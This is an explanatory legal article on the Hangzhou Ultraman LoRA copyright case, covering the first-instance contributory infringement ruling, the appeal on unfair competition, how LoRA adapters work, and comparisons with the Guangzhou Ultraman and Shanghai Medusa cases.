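# The appeal in the Hangzhou Ultraman LoRA copyright case

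## What was the case about, and what did the first court decide?

The Hangzhou Ultraman case is a Chinese copyright dispute over an online service where users made and shared AI-generated pictures of Ultraman, the hero of a Japanese science fiction franchise. On 25 September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court held the company behind the service liable for contributory infringement, which means helping someone else infringe while knowing, or having reason to know, that they are doing so. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court upheld that judgment on 30 December 2024. The case became widely known in February 2025, after the first court published an account of it.

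The plaintiff was Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development (SCLA), the Chinese licensee of Ultraman and the rights holder in the case. The court's published account left out the parties' names, and an early English summary, China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court*, presumed that the plaintiff was the Japanese studio Tsuburaya Productions. The law firm CMS names both parties in its case tracker. Writing about an earlier suit in Guangzhou, Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement* describes the licence as exclusive, and Wolters Kluwer's *Awaken, the warrior of light* adds that it includes the right to sue over copyright. The defendant, Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology, ran a platform for generating images and training models. The platform's Chinese name translates literally as "Tentacle AI", according to Shanghai YaoWang Law Offices' *News Release*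 (2025).

The Hangzhou Internet Court opened in 2017 and hears disputes that arise online, including copyright cases. The appeal in this case went to the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, whose decision is normally final. Under Article 10 of the *Civil Procedure Law of the People's Republic of China*, in China Daily's text (2015), the court of second instance is the court of last instance, though the law also provides for the retrial of judgments already in force.

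### How a LoRA works

An image model consists of layers, and each layer holds a large table of numbers, its weights. Retraining the whole model so that it draws one character well means adjusting all of those numbers and then storing a second full-size model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method for language models, Low-Rank Adaptation, which image services also use. It leaves the original table, W0, untouched and trains a correction to it:

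W = W0 + BA

B and A are narrow tables. If W0 has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W0, so the two can be added number by number. The rank r is small, and it sets the size of the add-on. A layer of 1,000 by 1,000 has 1,000,000 weights. At rank 8, B and A have 8,000 numbers each, so the add-on has 16,000, or 1.6% as many as the layer.

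B starts as all zeros, so at first the correction is zero and the model behaves as it did before. Training then changes only A and B until the output comes close to the examples. The user ends up with a small file, called a LoRA, that other people can load onto the same base model and remove again. For GPT-3, a very large language model, Hu and colleagues cut the stored file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

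A LoRA can generate images only when used with a base model. In the Hangzhou case, users supplied the Ultraman pictures, while the platform provided the base models and the training tool. Much of the legal argument was about how to divide responsibility between the users and the platform.

### From one user's upload to another user's picture

Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, set out the acts in the case in some detail, and the path of a single picture runs like this:

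1. A user uploads pictures of Ultraman. The platform supplies no training pictures.
2. The same user chooses a base model on the platform, adjusts the settings and starts the training. The platform's software produces a LoRA.
3. The user publishes the LoRA or shares a link to it. Its cover and sample pictures closely resemble Ultraman, and the platform hosts them.
4. A second user, who may never have uploaded anything, selects a base model, adds the Ultraman LoRA and types a prompt. The platform's software generates a new picture of Ultraman.
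5. The second user decides whether to keep the picture, download it, publish it or pass on a link.

*Develop-Fair Use for Artificial Intelligence* (Lou, 2025) also describes a more direct method than using a LoRA, in which users uploaded Ultraman pictures with a prompt and got images in the same style. The LoRA method is more troublesome for a copyright owner because any number of other people can use what one person uploads.

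### The platform's defences and the court's answers

The rights holder sued on 20 February 2024. It claimed unfair competition and infringement of its right of communication through information networks, which is the copyright owner's exclusive right under Chinese law to make a work available online. The copyright claim therefore concerned the posting and sharing of pictures and LoRAs, not any copying done during training.

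The platform's best argument was that its users had supplied the material, trained the LoRAs and published the results. The court agreed on direct infringement. Ran, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *China GenAI Litigation Update*, quote its finding that "the users issued commands determining the content generated and its intended audience". The platform had uploaded no reference images and published none of the infringing pictures, and the court saw no evidence that it had conspired with users. A platform can be a direct infringer if it puts infringing works online itself, but nobody had shown that this platform did so.

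In contributory infringement, users commit the infringement and the platform is liable for its own fault in letting it happen. The court again began with a concession, that providers "do not have a general obligation to pre-screen all contents". Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, draw the same principle from this and two other Chinese cases, and explain that such a duty would burden operators too heavily and hold back the technology. A provider is liable only if it is at fault for specific infringing acts. To decide whether the platform was at fault, the court considered its duty of care, meaning the precautions a court can expect given the service, the profit from it and how obvious the infringement is.

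The platform argued that its duties were very limited because it was a neutral tool. It said that it had put other people's open-source models online, and that training and image generation have many lawful uses. The court did not dispute the lawful uses, but it considered the platform's position in the industry. While the developer of an open-source model provides a general foundation, this company had adapted such models to particular uses, dealt directly with users and earned money from what they made. The court therefore found that it should have had a fair understanding of the content on its service.

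The platform's income was a separate factor. Users paid for memberships and points, and Hogan Lovells report that the platform also rewarded them for publishing models, sharing links and inviting friends. The rewards look more damaging than the membership fees, which the platform collected whatever members generated, because rewarding users for publishing models encouraged the step that made the Ultraman LoRAs available to strangers.

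The next issue was the safe harbour, the rule that shields an online service from damages if it did not know of an infringement and removes it once notified. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court published four typical cases, judgments that illustrate the law but are not binding. *守好网络法治防线 护航数字经济行稳致远* (2026), an article in the court's newspaper 人民法院报, describes them, and one shows the rule working as intended. An AI search engine had returned a link to pirated television series as its first result. The operator was not liable because it had not uploaded, edited or recommended the material, could not recognise the infringement automatically, and deleted the links on the day the rights holder complained.

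The Hangzhou platform lost on the issue of knowledge because the court found that the company should have known about the Ultraman LoRAs, though it did not find that anyone there actually knew. The court gave two main reasons for this finding.

One reason for finding that the platform should have known about the infringement was that it was easy to see. Ultraman is famous in China, where Wolters Kluwer says the franchise has something like cult status and dominant toy sales. Ultraman pictures and LoRAs appeared on the platform's homepage and under the headings "Recommendations" and "IP Works", and the LoRAs' covers showed the character. Hogan Lovells write that the platform actively featured the pictures. China IP Law Update, which follows the court's own publication closely, says only that a visitor would find them there, but even that is enough to support the finding. The court could reject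 a general duty to screen uploads and still blame the platform for missing these because nobody had to search through users' files to find Ultraman on the homepage.

The court's other reason was that the LoRA made the output predictable. Generated images are usually random, so a provider can hardly predict what a user will get or intervene beforehand. With the Ultraman LoRA loaded, however, the model reliably reproduced the character's features, and any user could reuse the file. The court concluded that the platform could identify the likely result, could intervene, and should have foreseen that infringing pictures would spread. This is the most original part of the reasoning, and it fits how a LoRA works. A published LoRA is a single file with a name and a cover picture, and an operator can take it down, unlike prompts, which are countless and short-lived. The argument is weaker for pictures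 made without a LoRA, where the output is less predictable and there is no such file to remove.

According to CMS, the company argued that it had included intellectual property clauses in its user agreement and started a notice-and-takedown procedure, and that the safe harbour required nothing more. The court pointed out that the platform had announced in the same agreement that it would not review what users uploaded and published, which did nothing to prevent infringement.

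CMS list the takedown procedure among the defences, while Hogan Lovells report that the evidence did not clearly show a complaint channel in a reasonably obvious place on the website. Both accounts can be right, because the company may have cited a procedure that visitors could not easily find, or one that it set up late. CMS give no date for the procedure.

The platform blocked Ultraman content and began to review material for intellectual property problems only after it received notice of the suit. The first court treated this as proof that the platform could have acted earlier and had not. It is somewhat uncomfortable to use a defendant's improvements as evidence against it, and the appeal court later counted the same measures in the platform's favour on the unfair competition claim. But the first court drew only a limited inference, about what the platform had been able to do all along.

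The court weighed these factors together and set no threshold for any of them. It held the platform liable for contributory infringement because it should have known of its users' infringements and had failed to take the necessary measures.

### The orders and the fair use remark

The rights holder asked the court to make the platform stop offering training and publication for Ultraman models, delete all related models, images and data, block the character and its keywords across the whole service, and pay RMB 300,000 for losses and legal expenses. The court awarded RMB 30,000 (about $4,200). It also ordered the platform to immediately delete the infringing pictures and LoRAs that users had published, stop making those LoRAs available for use, and take effective measures to prevent further infringement. The order covered the LoRAs even though a LoRA is a file of numbers that contains no viewable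 picture.

The court refused to order the deletion of all Ultraman material, saying that such an order "exceeds the defendant's legal obligations". It reasoned that users might be studying or enjoying pictures stored on the platform and never shown to anyone, and that the rights holder or its licensees might be using the service themselves.

In explaining this refusal the court made its much-quoted remark about fair use, the use of a work that needs no permission. Two lawyers at the firm Jincheng Tongda, 蔡 and 邱 (2026), in *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单*, quote the passage and place it in the part of the judgment that deals with remedies. The court reasoned that generative AI uses existing works in training, in principle, to analyse their ideas, language and style and to extract patterns for the creation of new works. Training keeps the works only temporarily and does not show them to the public. Such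 use "may be deemed fair use", in Lou's translation, so long as there is no evidence of any of the following:

- that the AI is meant to use the original expression of the work;
- that it has affected the normal use of the work;
- that it has unreasonably harmed the legitimate interests of the copyright owner.

The second and third conditions come almost word for word from Article 24 of the Copyright Law. But Article 24 first requires that the use fall under one of the circumstances listed in the law, and training a commercial model is not on the list. 蔡 and 邱 conclude that training without permission cannot meet this first requirement, and that the court found room for fair use outside the statutory circumstances. Ran and colleagues also describe the list as relatively closed, and say that the legal basis for stretching its catch-all clause to cover training is contested.

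Commentators disagree about how important the remark is. CMS calls the case "an important breakthrough" and the first Chinese judgment to hold that training generative AI is fair use. But Ran and colleagues say that the court mentioned fair use only to reject the demand for total deletion, and that there was no evidence that the platform had trained its own base model on Ultraman. Lou adds that the platform never invoked Article 24, so the court raised the point itself.

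The more cautious reading is better, with one correction. Ran and colleagues quote only the words about users who study or enjoy their stored pictures, but the passage in 蔡 and 邱 is clearly about training in general. The court therefore did give an opinion on training, but that opinion was conditional, and the court did not need it to find the platform liable. It also doesn't obviously help anyone who trains a LoRA like the ones in this case, because an Ultraman LoRA is meant to reproduce Ultraman's distinctive look, which is hard to reconcile with the first condition.

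The remark does fit the court's general approach, which was to judge each stage of generative AI separately. According to CMS, the court favoured a lenient standard for data input and training, and a stricter one for generating content and using it later. The orders also fit this approach, since they cover published pictures and LoRAs but not privately stored material.

The first court saw no need to consider the unfair competition claim because it had already found infringement and granted relief under the Copyright Law. The rights holder had invoked the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, whose general clause forbids business conduct that breaches good faith and business ethics. The platform had objected that a court should not judge the same act under two statutes, and this was the only defence that succeeded completely. Shanghai YaoWang Law Offices attribute longer reasoning to the first court,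 about neutral technology and a legitimate business model. Hogan Lovells place that reasoning in the appeal judgment, and Lou and China IP Law Update also report that the first court did not reach the question.

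## Who appealed, and what did the appeal court decide?

The rights holder had won on copyright but appealed, asking the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court to also find the platform liable for unfair competition. The court refused. No account mentions an appeal by the platform, so apparently nobody asked the higher court to reconsider the platform's liability for its users' infringements.

Li and colleagues give the appeal's case number as (2024) Zhe 01 Min Zhong No. 10332. "Zhe 01" stands for the intermediate court in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province, and "Min Zhong" marks a civil appeal. CMS says the appeal was filed on 28 October 2024 and decided on 30 December. Song and Wang, on the law blog China Law Insight, date the judgment to 20 December, but this is probably a mistake, since Hogan Lovells, Ma and colleagues, and 蔡 and 邱 also give 30 December.

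The higher court ruled in late December 2024, but news of the case spread in 2025. The Hangzhou Internet Court published its account on 10 February, six weeks after the ruling. Four days later, MLex's *Ultraman AI copyright infringement, fair use case clarified by Chinese court* (2025) credited "a local court" in Zhejiang with clarifying the law. China IP Law Update summarised the court's publication without mentioning an appeal. Early readers therefore learned mostly about the first judgment, and many could not have known that it was already final.

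According to Hogan Lovells, the rights holder appealed after the first court made no finding of unfair competition and awarded it a tenth of the money it had asked for. 蔡 and 邱 also name the plaintiff as the appellant. They write that it appealed only on unfair competition "等", a character that usually means "and so on" but sometimes just ends a list, so there may have been another ground, perhaps the size of the award. Nobody reports a ruling on anything except unfair competition, and the award stayed at RMB 30,000.

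The details of the appeal come from lawyers' summaries, and Hogan Lovells's is by far the fullest. They contain little about the platform's reply. CMS reports that the platform objected to having one act judged under two statutes, but does not say whether the platform raised this at first instance, on appeal or both times.

The rights holder probably wanted more than money from the unfair competition claim. Its copyright claim was about pictures and LoRAs that users had put online, and the platform was liable only for failing to stop them. The unfair competition claim also challenged the training and publishing service itself, so a win would have meant that the company's own way of doing business was wrongful.

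The platform in the Ultraman case apparently did not appeal. The accounts give no reason, though RMB 30,000 may have seemed cheaper than an appeal, and the company had already blocked Ultraman content. An appeal by the platform could have made the intermediate court address its duty of care directly, as happened in an earlier case from the same two courts. WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, summarises that dispute, which concerned "Fat Tiger", a cartoon that a user had sold without permission as an NFT, a digital token recorded on a blockchain. The Hangzhou Internet Court found that the marketplace had a higher duty of care because it profited from the trade and had strong control over it, and ordered it to pay RMB 4,000. The marketplace appealed, arguing that it charged users nothing for creating the tokens and that the first court had required too much checking from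 it.

### The general clause and its limits

The rights holder relied on Article 2 of the Anti-Unfair Competition Law, the general clause, which requires businesses to act voluntarily, equally, fairly and in good faith, and to observe the law and business ethics. Other articles prohibit particular practices, such as passing off goods as someone else's. Article 2 covers misconduct that the drafters did not foresee, so it is vague.

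The Supreme People's Court tried to make it less vague in an interpretation of March 2022. The law firm Han Kun explains the change in *新《反不正当竞争法司法解释》亮点快评* (2022). "Business ethics" now means the norms that people in a particular line of business commonly follow and accept. To decide whether a company has broken them, a court weighs:

- industry rules and commercial custom;
- the company's state of mind;
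- the free choice of the people it deals with;
- the effect on consumers, on competition and on the public interest.

A court may also consult codes of practice from regulators and trade associations. State of mind is only one factor, but it became important in the Ultraman appeal.

Under the same interpretation, a court may apply Article 2 only to conduct that disturbs competition and falls outside both the specific prohibitions and the patent, trade mark and copyright laws. If a court has already held someone liable for copyright infringement, it will not also support an unfair competition claim against them for the same act. These rules clearly support the appeal court's view that the statute supplements copyright law, although Hogan Lovells do not say which provisions the court cited.

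These limits exist because a vague clause could otherwise undo the boundaries of more precise laws. Copyright protects original expression, for a limited time and subject to exceptions. Copyright's limits would mean little if a company could lose a claim because of them and then win under "good faith". In *反不正当竞争法一般条款的保护限度* (2025), the legal scholar Liu Jianchen argues that Chinese courts have overprotected results that do not qualify for intellectual property rights. Liu would confine the clause to the claimant's main market and count harm only where a competitor's product substantially replaces the claimant's there. Under that test, the owner of a character would have to show that AI pictures were displacing its main business, and none of the accounts of the Ultraman appeal mentions such evidence.

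Li Hongjiang and Lü Ting, lawyers at the firm Guantao, write in *《反不正当竞争法》第二条的谦抑性适用* that since the 1993 law, courts have gone from a closed reading of the clause to an open one, then used it expansively, and now apply it with growing restraint. The Ultraman appeal fits this latest stage.

Even when applied with restraint, the clause can be useful in disputes over AI. China IP Law Update's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* reports that the Beijing Intellectual Property Court used Article 2 in March 2025 to protect a model that transforms users' pictures. The model belonged to Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, and a rival had violated Douyin's competitive interest in it. Douyin needed the clause because copyright law did not protect the model, whereas the Ultraman rights holder had already obtained a copyright remedy.

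### The rights holder's arguments

The rights holder argued that it was unfair competition to train, generate and publish 18 images and models that resembled Ultraman but were not quite Ultraman. Hogan Lovells call them "somewhat specious", which looks like a literal translation of a Chinese idiom for things that seem right but are not. The court answered that the claim still depended on the copyright in the Ultraman works, and so belonged under the Copyright Law. Where a court has already found infringement under that law, it should not assess the infringement again under a supplementary statute.

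This answer is convincing for pictures that infringe copyright. The rights holder already had a judgment, an order for deletion and damages, and also calling the same act unfair competition would have added little except perhaps more money. The answer is less complete for pictures too unlike Ultraman to infringe, because without a finding of infringement there is no double assessment to avoid. The court can still be right about those pictures, because copyright law decides how close a picture may come to a protected character, and a competition claim based only on that copyright should not change the limit. Hogan Lovells do not report whether the court sorted the 18 items into infringing and non-infringing ones, which would have shown how much this distinction mattered.

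The rights holder also challenged the service that let users train models on Ultraman and publish the results, calling it "targeted training". This argument was harder to treat as a copyright claim, because the right of communication through information networks covers making works available, not supplying a training tool, so the court had to decide it on the merits. The platform offered a general service which, the court found, produced Ultraman pictures or models only when particular users supplied particular Ultraman images or text.

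This describes the software fairly, since the same tool could have trained a LoRA on a cat or a style of watercolour. But it fits the person who uploaded the pictures better than the many later users, who could pick a finished Ultraman LoRA from the platform and type a prompt. The platform had also shown Ultraman material on its homepage and rewarded users for publishing models. Those facts don't prove that it designed its training service around Ultraman, but they make it more than a passive supplier of tools. The first court had used them to show this when it found the platform at fault under copyright law.

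The court also found too little evidence that the company had meant to breach good faith and business ethics, gain an improper competitive advantage through the platform, or harm other businesses. Shanghai YaoWang Law Offices, who do not separate the two judgments here, report the further reasoning that the business model aimed to widen the uses of generative AI and help users be creative, and that neither aim offends against good faith or commercial ethics. They also report that the technology was considered neutral, and that the fact that some users made pictures resembling protected works did not mean the platform had disrupted competition.

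The platform was at fault in copyright but not in unfair competition because the two claims have different standards. For contributory infringement, it was enough that the platform should have known what its users were doing, which is a finding of carelessness. For unfair competition, the court looked for something closer to dishonesty, and a company can miss an obvious infringement on its own homepage without having built its business to exploit it.

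The reasoning is weakest on the platform's financial gain. Popular characters attract users to an image service, and the platform earned money from memberships and points, so it plausibly gained something from Ultraman that a licensed competitor would have had to pay for. Encouraging creativity is too broad a purpose to answer this objection, because almost any image service could claim it. The lack of evidence is a stronger ground. Nothing in the summaries suggests that the rights holder proved how much traffic or income Ultraman brought in, or that the platform had chosen to depend on unlicensed characters.

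### Precautions taken after the suit

The court also said that a platform like this one should promptly identify and remove potentially infringing content, with reasonable terms of use, guidance for users and effective monitoring. It noted that the platform had introduced measures after the rights holder sued. In Hogan Lovells's account, these showed a "proactive attitude" and indicated that the business model was not meant to disrupt competition.

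The first court had treated the same measures as proof that the platform could have acted earlier. Hogan Lovells describe the company's attitude at that stage as passive and its measures as "reactive rather than proactive".

Strictly speaking, the two courts' rulings were consistent, because one considered whether the platform could have prevented infringement and the other whether it intended to compete unfairly. A company may be able to prevent infringement and neglect to do so without intending to compete unfairly.

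But the evidence of ability is much stronger than the evidence of intent. A company that installs a filter in March could very likely have installed it in January. The filter is weak evidence of why the company had none in January, because a company that had deliberately profited from Ultraman would also block the character once it was sued. Hogan Lovells itself writes that the measures served to reduce possible liability, so "proactive" describes them too favorably.

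There is a practical reason to give a defendant some credit for acting promptly, as the appeal court did. If later precautions could only count against a defendant, its lawyers might advise it to change nothing until the case was over, and infringing pictures would stay online in the meantime. But this better justifies a lighter remedy than a finding about what the company had intended before anyone complained. The result would have been the same without this argument, because the rights holder had failed to prove improper intent, and the statute's supplementary role ruled out the part of its claim that repeated the copyright case.

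### What the appeal court upheld

The appeal court upheld the judgment, which then became final. The platform remained liable for contributory infringement, the first court's orders stood, and the rights holder got nothing further from its appeal. Upholding the result doesn't necessarily mean that the appeal court examined and approved every step of the first court's reasoning.

Under China's Civil Procedure Law, an appeal court reviews the facts and law relevant to the appellant's requests. Under the Supreme People's Court's interpretation of that law, the court does not hear points that no party has raised, unless the first judgment breaks a legal prohibition or harms the state, the public or other people. An appeal on unfair competition therefore does not in itself reopen a copyright finding in the appealing rights holder's favour.

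The limit has exceptions, and Mondaq's *extract of annual report on issues of law application by nationwide courts* includes one from the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property cases of 2024. The second court could reverse the judgment and accept an alleged infringer's defence, even though that party had not appealed, because an effective ruling in another case had already established the same defence. No account of the Ultraman appeal reports anything similar, or shows the intermediate court reapplying the duty-of-care factors or deciding for itself whether the platform should have known about the Ultraman LoRAs.

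The appeal court expressly declined to comment on whether training on copyrighted works is fair use. 蔡 and 邱 attribute this to the scope of the appeal. The question was also not closely tied to the facts, since the first court's remark had been about training in general, while in this case users had chosen the Ultraman pictures and trained the LoRAs themselves. The appeal court did not need to decide whether a developer may train a base model on other people's works, and it neither approved nor rejected the first court's remark.

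Several commentators nevertheless attribute the first-instance court's decisions to the appeal court. Li and colleagues cite the case by its second-instance number and write that "the court" found constructive knowledge, meaning that the platform should have known, and therefore ordered it to pay. The first-instance court made both the finding and the order. Li and colleagues also write that the platform should have known about users training infringing LoRAs, although the infringement in question was the sharing of pictures and models online. Song and Wang correctly credit the first-instance court, though they seem to have the date wrong.

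Ma and colleagues list both courts above a single summary, which is accurate about the outcome but doesn't show which court gave which reasons. CMS also give a single summary, but under the intermediate court's name, so a reader could easily conclude that the fair use ruling they welcome came from the appeal court. Li and colleagues go further by including fair use for training among the principles that courts have drawn from three cases, two of them about Ultraman. Yet the Hangzhou appeal court refused to comment on that question, and the Guangzhou court in the other Ultraman case did not assess training, as 蔡 and 邱 point out.

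One general statement about copyright does seem to come from the appeal court. Hogan Lovells report the court as emphasising that findings of fault "should be simply limited to" rules such as the safe harbour and the red flag principle, "but" must balance copyright protection against innovation in AI. The red flag principle denies the safe harbour to a service that ignores an obvious infringement. The reported sentence contradicts itself, because a court cannot apply only those rules and also balance wider interests. A "not" is almost certainly missing, and the court meant that findings of fault should not be simply limited to those rules.

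With the missing word restored, the statement supports the first court's method of weighing several factors together. In a later case, it could help a rights holder if the platform's only defence was that it had removed what rights holders complained about, or help a platform if the rights holder's only argument was that the infringement was easy to see. But Hogan Lovells mention the statement in their comments on the case's implications, not in their account of the appeal judgment, and they do not connect it with any finding about this platform.

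## What standing has the case gained since the appeal?

Lawyers often cite the Ultraman LoRA case, but it has no known official rank among Chinese judgments. According to China IP Law Update, the Hangzhou Internet Court's account, published on 10 February 2025, goes through the duty-of-care factors one by one. This makes the reasoning easy to apply to another platform, but the account did not oblige any other court to follow it.

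### Guiding, reference and typical cases

An ordinary Chinese judgment binds the parties, not other courts. It can gain weight if a court or official body selects it for publication, and the weight depends on the kind of selection:

- **Guiding cases** come from the Supreme People's Court under rules it made in 2010. Lower courts should follow their approach in similar disputes.
- **Reference cases** are in the People's Court Case Database, which the Supreme People's Court runs. Judges must search it and consider similar cases. They may use one in their reasoning, but not as the legal basis of a ruling.
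- **Typical cases** come from both the Supreme People's Court and lower courts. They lack the status of guiding cases, but judges, lawyers and agencies routinely consult them as persuasive authority, according to China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Typical Intellectual Property Cases of People's Courts*.

No official list is known to include the Ultraman LoRA case. Provincial courts, city courts and copyright bodies publish many lists, so one of them may include it.

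The case's most obvious opportunity to gain standing came in April 2025, ten weeks after the Hangzhou court's publication. The Supreme People's Court's *Supreme Court Releases 2024 Typical Intellectual Property Cases of People's Courts* (2025) has eight cases, and the one on AI-generated content is about face-swapping. A company let users who watched advertisements or bought a membership replace the performer's face with their own in 13 short videos. The videos were nearly identical to a photographer's. A Shanghai court rejected the company's defence of neutral technology and ordered it to pay RMB 7,500. The Supreme People's Court did not explain why it preferred this case to others, but the facts are simpler than those in Hangzhou because the company supplied the copied videos itself, so the Shanghai court did not have to divide responsibility between a platform and its users.

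The case's absence from later lists is less significant. The National Law Review's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases 2025 Annual Report on Legal Application Issues* (2026) translates six copyright entries, none of them about Ultraman, but the report covers cases that ended in 2025, and the Hangzhou appeal ended two days too early to qualify. China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025* reports that the court's September 2025 selection includes the dispute over Douyin's image model. Unlike the Ultraman appeal, which mostly shows the limits of the general clause, that case shows what the clause can protect.

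The Hangzhou courts also promote their own judgments. *2023年杭州互联网法院版权典型案例及评析* (张, 卢 and colleagues, 2024) presents representative cases from 2023, when the Hangzhou Internet Court received 2,311 copyright disputes. The Ultraman LoRA case would fit naturally in a similar selection for 2024. The appeal court has called at least one other AI judgment an "exemplary case" for future rulings, according to *Surge in AI-related court cases* (Zhang, 2026). That judgment favoured a dismissed worker whose employer had said AI could replace him. Nobody reports similar praise for the Ultraman appeal.

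The case's standing therefore comes mainly from lawyers. Hogan Lovells write that it attracted widespread attention in the industry, and CMS include it in their case tracker. Song and Wang describe it as the first Chinese case to find an AI platform liable for contributory infringement. Mondaq's *Landmark ruling on AI generated content and copyright infringement in China* calls it the first Chinese case of its kind on the liability of AI platforms, which is too broad, because a court in Guangzhou had held an AI service liable seven months earlier.

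### The Guangzhou Ultraman case

The Guangzhou Internet Court decided its Ultraman case on 8 February 2024, twelve days before the same rights holder sued in Hangzhou. The defendant's website had a drawing function that used another company's model. A user could type "generate an Ultraman" and get a picture substantially similar to the character, without uploading anything or loading a LoRA.

蔡 and 邱 report that the court found the defendant company directly liable for infringing the rights of reproduction and adaptation. The pictures copied all or part of Ultraman's original expression, and some added new features to it. Relying on someone else's model was no defence, because the company had considerable control over the output.

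The Guangzhou court also found that the company had not taken reasonable care, because it had no complaints mechanism, did not warn users against infringing copyright and did not conspicuously label generated pictures. The court took these duties from China's interim rules for generative AI services, whereas the Hangzhou court concentrated on what the platform should have noticed. The Guangzhou court ordered the company to pay RMB 10,000 and to use measures such as keyword filtering to stop further infringing pictures.

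At first sight, the two Ultraman results seem reversed. The courts held the Guangzhou company to be a direct infringer, though it only connected its website to another firm's model, and the Hangzhou platform to be only a contributory infringer, though it supplied the models and the training tool itself.

The difference between the Hangzhou and Guangzhou rulings is explained more by the rights at issue than by what users did. Hangzhou users supplied the pictures and published the results, which is part of the explanation, but a user also asked for Ultraman in Guangzhou. The Hangzhou claim was about making works available online, so the court asked who had posted the pictures and LoRAs. Reproduction and adaptation concern making the picture, which the company's service did in Guangzhou. A reproduction claim in Hangzhou would have forced the court to decide who makes a copy when a user gives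 the command and a platform's software carries it out. The Hangzhou judgment is therefore weak authority for the view that a platform can never directly infringe through its users' prompts.

### The Medusa case in Shanghai

The Medusa case is much closer to the Hangzhou one, because it also involved LoRAs that a user trained on a platform. Medusa is a character in the Chinese animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*. A user named Li used more than twenty pictures of her from the series to train two LoRAs with the platform's tool, then published and sold the LoRAs. Other users could then generate pictures of Medusa by typing prompts. The copyright owner sued Li and the platform.

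The Jinshan District People's Court in Shanghai decided the case on 3 November 2025. The case summary *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company* reports that Li infringed the rights of reproduction and communication through information networks, but not the right of adaptation. The court reasoned that Li had contributed too little creativity for the LoRAs or the generated images to be new works. This is hard to reconcile with the Guangzhou judgment, in which a company infringed the right of adaptation through pictures that its users had requested with a few words.

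The Jinshan court cleared the platform. The Shanghai Intellectual Property Court upheld the judgment on 29 April 2026, a result that MLex's *Chinese court upholds copyright-infringement finding in AI model-training case* (2026) brought to English readers. The differences between the two platforms largely explain why one lost and the other won:

| | Hangzhou platform | Shanghai platform |
|---|---|---|
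| Review of uploads | Announced that it would not review what users uploaded and published | Reviewed LoRAs before publication and blocked plainly unlawful content |
| Complaints | No clear evidence of an easily visible channel | Had a report function on the LoRA's page |
| Response | Blocked Ultraman only after notice of the suit | Promptly removed the LoRAs after notice, updated its screening and forwarded the owner's notices |
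| Visibility | Ultraman appeared on the homepage and under "IP Works" | The appeal court found that ordinary attention would not reveal the infringement |
| Result | Liable for contributory infringement | Not liable |

The Shanghai appeal court said that comparing Li's pictures with the original Medusa took considerable judgment. This is the least secure part of the comparison with the Hangzhou case, because MLex describes Medusa as a popular character, and someone who knew the series might recognise her as quickly as Ultraman. But recognising a character is easier than deciding whether a picture copies enough of her protected design to infringe. There is also no report that the Shanghai platform displayed Medusa as prominently as the Hangzhou platform displayed Ultraman.

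The precautions are a stronger reason for the different results, because a platform that checks uploads can still miss an infringing LoRA without being careless.

The Medusa case also limits the Hangzhou court's argument from predictable output. The Medusa LoRAs made output about as predictable as in the Hangzhou case, yet the Shanghai platform was not liable. Predictable output may increase what a court expects of a platform, but the two cases suggest that it is not enough for liability unless the infringement is obvious or the platform's precautions are poor.

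In the Medusa case, the Shanghai appeal court discussed the platform's duty of care, whereas the Hangzhou appeal was mainly about unfair competition. The Hangzhou case's reasoning on the duty of care therefore comes from the first-instance court, whose result was upheld on appeal. None of the accounts reports that either Shanghai court relied on the Hangzhou judgment.

### When training counts as copying

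The Shanghai appeal court used Li's case to narrow the meaning of reproduction. The Jinshan court had found copying when Li extracted the pictures and throughout the training, publication and use of the LoRAs. The appeal court agreed that Li had infringed the right of reproduction, but placed the infringement later. 蔡 and 邱 quote its reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Copying a work means fixing it in a new copy from which the work can appear again, directly or indirectly.
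2. Training a LoRA stores a compressed statistical pattern, not an encoding of the original pictures.
3. A trained LoRA will not necessarily produce the pictures on which the user trained it.
4. Other people gain access to the work only when the LoRA generates a substantially similar picture, so only then is the copying complete.

On this view, training on a protected picture does not infringe the right of reproduction if the model never outputs anything similar. The Hangzhou court's fair use remark could protect much of the same training, but for a different reason. Fair use excuses copying, while the Shanghai court found that training alone had not completed any copying to excuse.

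The second step fits how a LoRA works, but the conclusion is harder to defend for a LoRA trained to draw one character. If such a file reliably produces Medusa on request, it arguably meets the court's own definition of a copy, which is something from which the work can appear again indirectly. The court also gives little attention to the pictures that Li saved and uploaded before training, which were ordinary digital copies regardless of what the LoRA later contained.

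The Hangzhou court ordered the deletion of LoRAs as well as pictures. Under the Shanghai reasoning, an unused LoRA would not infringe the right of reproduction. The two positions are compatible because the Hangzhou order protected a different right, and a court may order a tool removed to prevent further infringement. But a platform that wanted to keep a character LoRA online could now cite the Shanghai judgment.

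### The Supreme People's Court's document of September 2026

On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued a 24-article "opinion", its first document devoted to AI disputes. 新京报's *最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性* (2026) gives the opinion's number as Fa Fa [2026] No. 10. The opinion guides lower courts in applying existing statutes and is not legislation.

Its approach to copyright resembles the Hangzhou court's. Meng (2026), in *最高法发布重要《意见》：对这两个问题暂不作规定*, reports an explanation by Li Jian, who heads the court's intellectual property division. Nobody escapes liability just because an AI generated the infringing content, and liability should match each party's control and duty of care. Courts should consider:

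- the technology and business model;
- each party's part in generating the content;
- who supplied the training data;
- the precautions taken;
- the profit made.

The Hangzhou court had considered nearly all of these factors. The list omits the court's other main factor, how famous the work was and how obvious the infringement was, but it is open-ended. The factor about training data could help a platform whose users upload their own pictures, though the court still held the Hangzhou platform contributorily liable.

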